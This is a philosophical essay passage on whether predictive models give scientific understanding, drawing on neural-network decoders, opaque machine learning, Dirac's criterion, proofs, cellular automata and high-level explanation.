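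Chirimuuta argues that in parts of neuroscience, models have become better at predicting but worse at helping scientists understand. One example is a device for paralysed people. Electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement record how often neurons fire, and a program called a decoder uses these recordings to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

A decoder from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires fastest for movement in one direction, and that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. Suppose four neurons fire fastest for right, up, left and down, and normally fire 20 times a second. For a movement to the right and upward, at 60 degrees above the horizontal, they might fire about 25, 29, 15 and 11 times a second. The "right" neuron fires about 10 more times a second than the "left" one, and the "up" neuron about 17 more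 than the "down" one. An arrow 10 across and 17 up points at about 60 degrees, so the decoder moves the cursor that way.

This method is easy to understand, and researchers used it for nearly thirty years. But Chirimuuta notes that neuroscientists no longer believe its assumptions, including that favourite directions are spread evenly. It works partly because the user's brain adjusts to the decoder's errors. Later decoders also used an estimate of where the movement was heading, which smoothed out noise. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to convert firing rates directly into movements, without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. The networks move the cursor faster and more accurately, and work better when the recordings change from day to day. But what the neurons represent is still controversial, and researchers can't find it out by inspecting the networks.

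Research on vision followed the same pattern. Early models of certain neurons add up the light in one part of the visual field, subtract the light in another part, and convert the result into a firing rate. They predict responses to dots and bars of light quite well but responses to photographs poorly. Artificial neural networks do much better. Chirimuuta describes one that was trained on the responses of cells in the eye to flickering random dots and then predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do.

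If the early models were wrong, it is hard to say in what sense they gave understanding. Someone who trusts only predictions could say that they gave only a pleasant feeling of understanding. Chirimuuta replies that understanding doesn't have to consist of true beliefs, and often comes from simplifications that scientists know to be false. A less radical answer, which seems to work for the vision models, is that they were roughly true within limits, because more light in the right place does make these neurons fire more, at least for simple images. This answer works less well for a simple model that is wrong even about the simple cases.

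Chirimuuta doesn't claim that science must always give up understanding to get better predictions. Newton's laws provided both. How well scientists can understand a model also depends on their knowledge and tools, so someone may yet work out what these networks compute.

### Learning about the world from an opaque network

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists mostly don't need to understand a network to understand something else with its help. On this account, the usual limit on what they can understand this way is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world.

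Sullivan starts with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin are placed on a chequerboard, with some squares left empty. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. So a whole city could become segregated through its residents' mild preferences alone. The first evidence of whether this had happened in any real city came many years later, and until then the model had what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. That uncertainty was the same whether people ran the model with coins or on a computer, and however they wrote the program.

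Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Result | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 78 medical conditions a patient will develop, from past records | About 15% more accurate than alternatives | Partial: it seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests |
| Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Its developers say it beats dermatologists | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer |
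| Which of two people is gay, from dating-site photographs | Right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, with five pictures of each person | Very weak: it picks up grooming and the way people pose |

The developers of the third network suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan thinks it doesn't, since hormones don't explain how people pose for photographs. The mole network, however, can help doctors understand why a mole needs treatment. All three networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why one provides understanding and another doesn't.

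The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree. They point out that the comparison shows that evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Showing that would require comparing networks that differ in opacity.

They also question one of Sullivan's analogies, in which a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) without knowing how it does so, because the scientist knows what a factorial is. The user of a network that recognises handwritten digits doesn't know in the same way what function the network computes. If the images are 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are about 10^236 of them. People have labelled some 70,000 in a standard collection, and nobody has a short rule for the rest.

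Räz and Beisbart mainly argue that "understanding" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, it is enough that a network predicts accurately, shows that a certain kind of prediction is possible, or suggests what to investigate next. If any of these counts as understanding, Sullivan's claim is right but not very interesting. The strong sense is explanatory understanding, which requires something close to the actual explanation. They argue that we can't get this from a network without knowing whether it succeeds for the right reasons.

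In one of their examples, researchers trained several models on the same hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model, whose rules the researchers could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have killed some of them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it might have learned the same thing and they had no way to check.

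Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty, because the records didn't show what happens to asthma patients without special care. Räz and Beisbart answer that the two problems can't be separated, because finding out which features a network relies on is part of understanding it. This seems right in the asthma case. A trial could in principle have revealed the problem without anyone looking inside a model, but someone would first have had to suspect it, and the suspicion came from reading a rule. The point matters less for weather networks, because new measurements arrive every day and soon reveal mistakes.

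### When the predictor has a model of its own

So far the question has been what people understand. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, asks whether the predictor itself might understand something, and offers a definition that doesn't require language or consciousness. A system understands a property of some target, such as the path of a storm, if it meets four conditions:

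- It contains a model of some aspect of the target that is good enough for the purpose.
- The model systematically tracks the property and has not just memorised it.
- Stable rules connect the terms of the model to the target, such as fixed steps for turning measurements into inputs and outputs into forecasts.
- The system can use the model to work out facts about the property, at least approximately.

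Freeborn says that understanding goes beyond the ability to predict, and gives the example of three people who studied the planets, each of whom understood more than the one before. Tycho Brahe measured the planets' positions and could predict the next few by filling in the gaps. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

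Memorising is the opposite extreme. Freeborn tests for it by comparing the length of the data with the combined length of a rule and whatever the rule fails to capture. If the combined length is shorter, the system has found a pattern, as when Ted Chiang's file of sums shrinks to a calculator program. A table of every product of two two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries and gives the same answers as the school method within that range. On the view that prediction is enough, the table and the method are equally good until someone asks for a product outside the table, such as 123 × 45. On Freeborn's account, only the method tracks multiplication, whether or not anyone asks for such a product.

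A short rule can still be the wrong one. For example, a network that tells wolves from dogs by detecting snow has compressed its training pictures very well. Freeborn therefore suggests changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the background, and checking that the predictions are still correct.

Researchers have run similar tests on weather networks. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave a network artificial situations, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and found that the simulated atmosphere responded much as physics predicts. But when Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a network on records without the strongest hurricanes, it couldn't forecast them and predicted weaker storms instead. When they removed the strongest storms from only one ocean, the network forecast that ocean's strongest storms better, apparently because it could use what it had learned from other oceans.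 A lookup table couldn't have done this, but a system that fully understood the physics of hurricanes shouldn't have needed examples of the strongest ones.

Freeborn expects this kind of unevenness and calls it fractured understanding. Networks often track real patterns, but through many pieces that each work in a limited range, where a physicist would use a few general principles. The Transmitter describes another example, a network that learned from simulated orbits and could predict where planets would go but failed to uncover the laws behind their movements.

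Even if a weather network understands storms in this sense, the people who use it may not. The tracking happens inside the network, so a forecaster who sees only the maps may not know which patterns it relies on or where they stop working. Even someone who cares only about forecasts will want to know at least where they stop working before trusting the network with a hurricane stronger than any on record.

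## The view that understanding means seeing consequences without running the calculation

A hot cup of tea cools at a rate proportional to how much hotter it is than the room. If the room is at 20 degrees, the equation is

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

where T is the temperature of the tea, t is the time, and k is a positive number that depends on the cup. A student can solve this with calculus, but we can see a good deal without solving it. The tea cools more and more slowly as it approaches 20 degrees. It never gets colder than the room, because at 20 degrees the right-hand side is zero. A drink from the fridge warms up, because T − 20 is then negative.

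Dirac said he understood an equation if he could figure out the characteristics of its solution without solving it. Feynman repeated the remark in a lecture, which the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009) quotes. He added that students can know the equations of physics thoroughly as mathematics and still not understand the physics.

Some people apply Dirac's standard to every system. On their view, someone who can only carry out a system's steps doesn't yet understand it, however reliably they reach the right answer. Running a copy of a neural network therefore doesn't count as understanding it, even though the copy predicts the output perfectly.

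In an interview with *Omni* magazine, reproduced in the mailing-list post *What comes first, the equation or the explanation?* (2011), Feynman said that until you understand, "you're just solving equations". But he also said that nobody is very good at seeing the consequences of an equation, and he thought Dirac might have exaggerated, because solving equations may be how people gain the experience they need.

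### A criterion for scientific theories

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) turned this idea into a criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculations. They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory intelligible to them. In de Regt's later version, the explanation must also fit the observations and not contradict itself.

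Their example is the theory that a gas consists of molecules flying about freely, which cause pressure by bouncing off the walls of the container. If you heat the gas, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If you squeeze the gas into a smaller space, the molecules hit the walls more often, and the pressure also rises. You can even get some numbers this way. If the volume halves and the temperature stays the same, each patch of wall gets twice as many hits, so the pressure doubles. If the molecules move twice as fast, the hits are twice as hard and twice as frequent, so the pressure quadruples.

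De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* that scientists need this ability even if they can calculate, because they have to build a model of whatever they want to explain, and the theory doesn't determine which details to leave out. Someone who treats gas molecules as tiny balls that don't attract one another needs some idea of how this will affect the results.

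A simulation can also produce the right result without giving the people who run it much understanding. In 2024 Price and colleagues simulated a black hole tearing a star apart to find out why such events give off visible and ultraviolet light. The simulation produced a bubble of gas around the wrecked star, with a surface at the right temperature to emit that light. De Regt and colleagues hold that astrophysicists understand the light once they can trace how it arose, for example through a simulation whose characteristic consequences they grasp.

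*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) uses the criterion to judge what scientists have learned from computers. In one case, chemists simulated ammonia (NH₃) under very high pressure. They expected densely packed NH₃ molecules but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The chemists realised that some molecules were passing a hydrogen nucleus to others, much as acids do to bases. They can now apply this idea to other materials under pressure without simulating them. By contrast, if a computer found the best material for batteries, chemists would gain no understanding unless they could use the principle behind it elsewhere.

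### Why the criterion depends on the scientist

A theory can be intelligible to one scientist and not to another. Some astrophysicists picture a star changing over time and see what their assumptions lead to, while others prefer a long mathematical derivation. Standards of intelligibility also change over time. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding something in physics was whether we could make a mechanical model of it. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, but later physicists got used to the idea and worked with it easily.

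Physicists had a similar argument about quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Erwin Schrödinger thought his version was more intelligible because people could picture it. Werner Heisenberg replied that this made hardly any sense. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), Heisenberg wrote in 1927 that physicists understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively "in all simple cases" and have checked that it never contradicts itself. Heisenberg's criterion doesn't require a picture, and it is close to de Regt and Dieks's.

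De Regt and Dieks therefore make intelligibility depend on the scientists' skills and on the period they work in. One can still test whether a particular physicist can say what will happen to a gas, so intelligibility isn't a matter of taste.

De Regt and colleagues think passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but not the only way to show it. They think the test suits physics best and that other sciences may need different ones. So the view that people who can't see consequences don't understand goes further than de Regt does.

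### The digits in the middle

Someone who understands multiplication can see only some properties of a product without doing the full calculation. For example, 7,342 × 8,619 must be even, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. Its last two digits depend only on the last two digits of each number, and 42 × 19 = 798, so it ends in 98. Rounding the numbers to 7,300 and 8,600 gives an estimate of about 63 million. Many people multiply correctly without knowing why the method works, and they might see none of this before finishing the calculation.

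The exact answer is 63,280,698. There is no known easy shortcut for the digits in the middle. The thousands column, for example, contains four digit products:

7 × 9 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 106

The columns to the right carry over another 4, which makes 110, so the thousands digit is 0. If they had carried over 3, it would have been 9. All eight digits of the two numbers help determine this digit, so we can't find it by looking at just the first or last digits of each number.

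The difference grows with the length of the numbers. For two 1,000-digit numbers, multiplying their last digits gives the last digit of the answer. To find the middle digit, we need the thousand digit products in its column, and usually those in about six more columns to get the carry right. That makes about 7,000 products, far fewer than the million in long multiplication, but still too many for anyone to do at a glance.

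This matters little if a person only has to see *characteristic* consequences, because nobody would call the thousands digit of one product characteristic of multiplication. But then someone has to decide which consequences count as characteristic.

We understand large language models much less well by this test. An engineer with the weights can tell that the model gives a probability for every next word, and that the same text always produces the same probabilities, but this is true of nearly every language model. Predicting a French answer to a French question doesn't count either, because people learn to expect that from earlier outputs, not from the weights.

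### Checking a proof and understanding it

The same problem arises with proofs. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Beyond World Models* that a proof is much like a computation, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person who checks every step is therefore running the proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether this is the same as understanding it. He wrote that for some people it is, but most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

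In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that is easy to check and hard to understand. It concerns prime numbers that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, such as 13, and shows that each of them is the sum of two squares. For 13, we first list all the ways to write it as x² + 4yz, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. There are three:

(1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1)

For any prime of this kind, Zagier gives a rule that sorts the triples into pairs and leaves exactly one over, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z pairs them in a different way. Because the number is odd, at least one triple has no partner under this swap, which means that its y and z are equal. For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), and 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

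Anyone who knows school algebra can check Zagier's pairing rule, but nothing in the proof suggests how someone would come up with the rule. According to Gupta and Pruthi, many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it.

The philosopher and logician Avigad (2026) holds in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematical understanding consists of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and could also discover the proof and others like it. Gupta and Pruthi take three more abilities from Avigad's earlier work: outlining the whole proof, telling the key steps from the routine ones, and explaining why a step was to be expected.

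Avigad compares two proofs of another fact about sums of squares. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares. In general,

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

If a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, this gives 5 × 13 = 4² + 7² = 16 + 49 = 65.

One proof just multiplies out the brackets. The left-hand side becomes a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c², which for our numbers is 36 + 4 + 16 + 9. On the right-hand side, the two squares are

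(ac − bd)² = a²c² − 2abcd + b²d² = 36 − 24 + 4 = 16

(ad + bc)² = a²d² + 2abcd + b²c² = 16 + 24 + 9 = 49

The 2abcd terms cancel, so the two sides are equal. Every step is easy, but Avigad says the proof leaves the result mysterious. The proof depends on a term that cancels, and a reader can't see why anyone would think of including it.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. If we change the sign of the i part, we get the number's conjugate, a − bi. A number times its conjugate is called its norm:

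(a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

So the norm of a Gaussian integer is always a sum of two squares, and every sum of two squares is the norm of one. Now, i and −i are both square roots of −1, and if we swap them throughout a correct calculation, it stays correct. This means that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. It follows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which is what we wanted to prove. For 5 and 13,

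(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 6 + 4i + 3i − 2 = 4 + 7i

and the norm of 4 + 7i is 16 + 49.

Someone who knows the second proof can see more without calculating. Since 3 − 2i has the same norm as 3 + 2i, we can use it instead and may find another way to write 65 as a sum of two squares. The product (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i, which gives 65 = 8² + 1². We can also guess that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² has the same form, because the same argument works with a square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2 × 4². We could check these results by multiplying out brackets, but only once we had thought of them.

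Computers have made the difference between checking and understanding more important. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy that followed arose mainly because mathematicians still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

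### Is a shortcut just another algorithm?

Multiplying the last digits of two numbers is also a procedure, and so is rounding the numbers and multiplying the results. A critic could say that people who use these shortcuts are running faster algorithms, and that someone who knows only the slow one lacks speed, not understanding. Feynman came close to saying this in *The Character of Physical Law*, where he described the philosophies behind physical laws as "really tricky ways to compute consequences quickly". Krenn and colleagues quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said machines often surprised him because he hadn't calculated enough or had calculated carelessly. If those are the only causes of surprise, enough careful calculation would prevent it.

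De Regt denies that understanding is a matter of following rules. Höhl explains in *Scientific Understanding* that, for De Regt, scientists need skills that they acquire through practice and can't fully put into words, and they have no general rule for choosing a simplification that will suit a new problem. This doesn't quite answer the critic, because a skill that nobody can put into words might still be an algorithm that the brain runs. That possibility isn't a problem for Avigad, because on his account understanding depends on which abilities someone has, regardless of whether a brain, a program or a neural network produces them.

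I would put more weight on how far a person's shortcuts reach.

Memorising the rule for the last digit of a product gives a pupil one more algorithm. If the pupil also knows that the rule works because everything else in the product is a multiple of ten, they can adapt it to the last two digits, or to numbers in base eight. In base eight, 5 × 5 is three eights and a one, so the product of two numbers that end in 5 must end in 1. The best test of this kind of understanding is therefore a question that the person hasn't prepared for.

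### Skill with a false theory

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. Like many scientists of the time, he thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. He thought caloric drives an engine by falling from a higher temperature to a lower one, just as water drives a wheel by falling to a lower place. One can see from this picture, without calculating anything, that an engine needs somewhere cold as well as somewhere hot. This conclusion is correct even though caloric doesn't exist, and it led Carnot to an early form of the second law of thermodynamics.

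De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding is a skill, and that a theory can provide it without being true. Scientists often rely on models they know to be unrealistic, so if understanding required truth, they might rarely achieve it. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, replace the requirement of truth with effectiveness, which means that scientists find the theory easy to use and that it reliably helps them make correct predictions, solve practical problems or develop better science.

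Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, agree that a theory must be intelligible, but argue that the deepest understanding also requires enough truth and accuracy. A reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, worries about just-so stories, which people invent to fit the facts. Such a story can be easy to use, be consistent and fit every observation, yet explain nothing. The reviewer also notes that de Regt accepts that a flagpole's shadow can explain its height in some contexts.

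Carnot's picture of heat as falling water fails when we ask how much heat reaches the cold end of an engine. Less heat arrives there than enters, because the engine turns some of it into work. Carnot expected all of it to arrive, just as all the water that turns a wheel arrives at the bottom.

The same thing can happen with a machine that multiplies. Suppose it uses halving and doubling, but its owner thinks it uses long multiplication. The owner can correctly predict the size and last digit of every answer, because these don't depend on the method. Then suppose a fault makes the machine leave out the first number it should add. For 47 × 36, the owner would expect it to leave out 282 and give 1410, but it leaves out 36 and gives 1656. The owner understands multiplication but has a false theory of the machine, which only a counterfactual question reveals.

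### Simple rules that seem to have no shortcut

Some systems may not allow the kind of foresight Dirac had in mind. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram found candidates among cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its colour in the next row depends on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

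If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 30 makes a cell black below the patterns 100, 011, 010 and 001, and white below the other four. Starting from a single black cell, the first four rows are

0001000

0011100

0110010

1101111

The middle column of rule 30 starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and Wolfram could find no pattern in it. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through the days in between. Wolfram thought that many systems allow no such shortcut, so nobody can find out what they will do with much less work than it takes to run them. He called this computational irreducibility. In 2019 he offered a $10,000 prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in the column always takes at least about n steps.

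Requiring a shortcut to every consequence seems too strict a test of understanding. If Wolfram is right about rule 30, nobody could understand it by that test, even though the rule can be learned in a minute. Some facts about rule 30 are easy to see in advance. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after 1,000 steps it is 2,001 cells wide. If the first row is random, about half the cells in every later row will be black, because changing the colour of the cell above and to the left of a given cell always changes that cell's colour.

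The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that a coarser description of a cellular automaton can often predict its behaviour. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a rule for the blocks that always agrees with the cells' behaviour. With blocks of up to four cells, they found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. They found no such rule for the other 16, including rule 30.

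Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black only when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black. From most starting rows it produces a disorderly pattern. We group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Two neighbouring cells can both be black only below 1111 or 1001. Since 1001 can't produce a third black cell next to them, three black cells in a row must have five black cells above them. Those five must have seven above them, and those seven must have nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

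This makes the blocks completely predictable. A run of ten black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps, so it disappears after fifteen steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

However, we learn very little about most rows from the blocks. If the first row is random, a given block has a 1 in 8 chance of being black. After three steps the chance is 1 in 512, and after six it is 1 in 32,768. Soon nearly every block counts as white, while the cells inside the blocks keep changing in ways that the coarse description leaves out. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a gas either, but its coarse description gives the pressure and temperature, which are what most people want to know.

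## The view that some explanations exist only at a high level

Someone who could follow every molecule in a gas could predict everything the gas does without thinking of its temperature. On the view that some explanations exist only at a high level, this person would still be missing something true about the gas, and more detail about the molecules wouldn't supply it.

### Why one domino never falls

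The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), imagines a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so one row can carry many signals. The rows split, join and form loops, and with the right timing they can carry out a calculation. This computer tests whether a number is prime, meaning it has no divisors except 1 and itself.

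To test whether 641 is prime, you place 641 dominoes in the input row and tip over the first one. One loop checks whether 641 is divisible by 2, another checks 3, and so on. If a loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch. If no loop finds one, a signal runs down the prime stretch instead.

Nine divisions are enough to show that 641 is prime. If it were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be 25 or less, because 26 × 26 is already 676. Dividing 641 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 12, 14 and 20, so nothing in the divisor stretch moves.

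An onlooker who doesn't know what the machine is for points at a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. We could answer that the domino before it never falls. This is true, but the onlooker can ask the same question about that domino. Gupta and Pruthi trace the chain all the way back and find only that none of the motion that began with the first domino ever includes this one. We could also answer that 641 is prime. The two answers help with different counterfactual questions:

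| What if ... | "Its neighbour never fell" | "641 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| someone had knocked the neighbour over by hand? | The domino would have fallen | No answer |
| the input had been 642? | No answer | It would have fallen, because 642 = 2 × 321 |
| the input had been 643? | No answer | It would have stayed up, because 643 is prime |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a good low-level account would cover the whole network and not just one neighbouring domino. Someone with the full layout could simulate the machine with 642 dominoes and see whether the domino stays standing. But simulating it for many numbers gives only a list of those that leave the domino standing, starting 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, and a person could extend that list for years without noticing that these are the primes.

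### A square peg and a round hole

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gives a simpler example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cube-shaped peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. This is because the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole but too wide for the round one, since its face measures 15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches from corner to corner.

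A physicist with unlimited computing power could instead start from the position of every atom in the peg and the board, and calculate every path the peg's atoms might take. Some paths would lead through the square hole and none through the round one. Putnam denies that this explains anything. If people insist on calling it an explanation, he says, "it is just a terrible explanation".

His reasons are that the calculation hides the geometry among accidental facts, such as where a particular carbon atom is, and that it applies only to a peg with exactly these atoms in these places, which will never exist again. The geometrical explanation covers every rigid peg of this size, and would still hold if matter didn't consist of atoms. We can also work out from it that the peg would go through a round hole 1.4 inches across.

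Putnam's main interest is the mind. He says that "we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter", because he thinks psychology explains what people do by the way their minds are organised, whatever they are made of.

### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who know physics so well that they can predict human behaviour from particles alone. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, argues in a passage on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance* that they could still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the market would have carried on in much the same way if the broker had used other words or someone else had placed the order. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed the pattern. Dennett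 compares them to someone who doesn't realise that different spark plugs would work equally well in the same engine.

He then imagines a prediction contest. The phone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and her side of the conversation shows that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and has been asked to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating the whole journey, including how the car brakes at a junction and just misses another car. The human did none of this calculation, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

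The Martians could catch up, because they can also calculate what would happen if the broker's fingers moved differently. If they tried enough variations, they would find that most make no difference to the market. But they would have to think of trying them, and of treating thousands of different movements as the same order. They don't need to do either to predict perfectly what the broker will actually do.

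### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that such patterns are really there, even for creatures who can do the physics. His test, like Freeborn's, compares lengths. A pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing each dot as black or white takes 900 bits (yes-or-no facts). If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, one short sentence describes the picture. If nine dots break this rule, we can add a list of their positions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list takes another 90 bits. Even if a quarter of the dots break the rule at random, a good code based on it saves nearly a fifth of the 900 bits. If half of them do, the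 rule saves nothing and no pattern is left.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid of square cells. Each cell has eight neighbours and is either on or off. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, move across the grid, and in principle one could build a computer out of gliders and similar groups. One design would need about ten trillion cells.

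Suppose this computer is playing chess against itself. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly, just as the Martians predict the broker. Someone who knows it is playing chess can instead look for White's best move, and in a few minutes predict the result of a few hundred thousand steps. This is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. Someone without the idea of chess could watch the cells forever and see only flickering.

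### When the details stop mattering

A short description can still be a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed the system. The philosopher of science James Woodward therefore starts from interventions, which are changes that someone makes to part of a system from outside, such as adding a domino. Woodward (2018), in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, describes when we may replace many low-level variables with a few high-level ones. For a given outcome, the full condition has three parts:

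- Some interventions on the high-level variables change the outcome.
- Some interventions on the low-level variables change it too.
- Once we have fixed the high-level variables, no further intervention on the low-level variables that is consistent with those fixed values changes the outcome.

Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant if changing them makes no further difference to the outcome once the high-level variables are fixed. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) considers this irrelevance central to how far a high-level explanation can stand on its own.

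The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet card and pecks. If we fix only whether the card is red, changing the shade makes no difference to whether the pigeon pecks. If we fix only whether the card is scarlet, the shade can still matter, because crimson and blue cards are both not scarlet, but the pigeon pecks only at the crimson one. So of the two, only "red or not" meets the condition.

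For the dominoes, the outcome is whether a particular domino in the divisor stretch falls, and the high-level variable is whether the number in the input row is prime. Changing the input from 641, which is prime, to 642, which is composite, makes the domino fall. The domino stays up if we change 641 to another prime, such as 643 or 647, and still falls if we change 642 to another composite number, such as 644 or 645. Using heavier dominoes doesn't change the outcome either, as long as each one can still knock over the next.

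Other changes break the condition. If we glue down the first domino in the divisor stretch, the ones after it stay up even for 642. If we push one over by hand, the ones after it fall even for 641. And if the builders forgot the loop for 11, the domino falls for 120 but not for 121, which is 11 × 11, although neither number is prime. So we have to add to the condition that nobody interferes and that the machine works properly. That the machine works properly is also a high-level fact, since a great many layouts would work.

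Whether the condition holds also depends on the outcome we ask about. Suppose the loops run one after another, starting with 2, and the onlooker asks how soon the domino falls. For 642, the first loop finds a divisor, but for 649, which is 11 × 59, no loop finds one until the loop for 11. Both numbers are composite, so to explain the timing we need to know the smallest divisor.

Woodward accepts that the condition often holds only approximately, for most changes or for the likely ones. He also claims less than Putnam does. He says that when the condition holds, the high-level explanation is no worse than a low-level one and has the advantage that people can give it. This doesn't show that the low-level explanation would be worse for someone who could give both.

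### Whether the low-level account is enough

Anyone who knows the laws of physics and the position of every atom in the peg can in principle work out the peg's width and rigidity. If the low-level facts imply the high-level ones, what could a person who knows all the low-level facts be missing?

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, agrees that the atomic account of the peg contains far more than most people want to know, but thinks it is still an explanation. He contrasts it with the suggestion that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, which explains nothing because the colour is irrelevant. He describes this as the difference "between explaining too much and not explaining at all". Similarly, scientists look for the harmful substances in smoke to find out why smoking causes cancer. Even if different cigarettes contain different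 harmful substances, the chemistry still explains why people get ill.

Sober also questions the argument that the atoms don't matter because the peg would still have gone through if they had been different, as long as its size and shape were the same. To show that the size and shape explain the result instead of the atoms, we would have to ask what would have happened if the size and shape had been different and the atoms exactly the same. But the atoms fix the size and shape, so that situation is impossible.

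This is a good reply to Putnam's claim that the atomic account explains nothing. But someone can have the atomic account without having the geometrical explanation, because people don't know everything that follows from what they know. Kolmogorov knew all about long multiplication and still missed the faster method. To work out from the layout of the dominoes that this one falls only for composite numbers, a person needs the idea of a prime and a proof that the loops test enough divisors, and could watch every domino in the machine without acquiring either.

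The claim that some explanations exist only at a high level is too strong if it means that the low-level facts do not determine everything about the system. It is more plausible if it means that a person could know all those facts, predict everything correctly and still lack the explanation.

### What pushes the dominoes

Each domino falls because its neighbour hits it, so the primality of 641 seems to cause nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about the mind. If processes in the brain are enough to cause a person's movements, it is hard to see what a separate mental cause could add.

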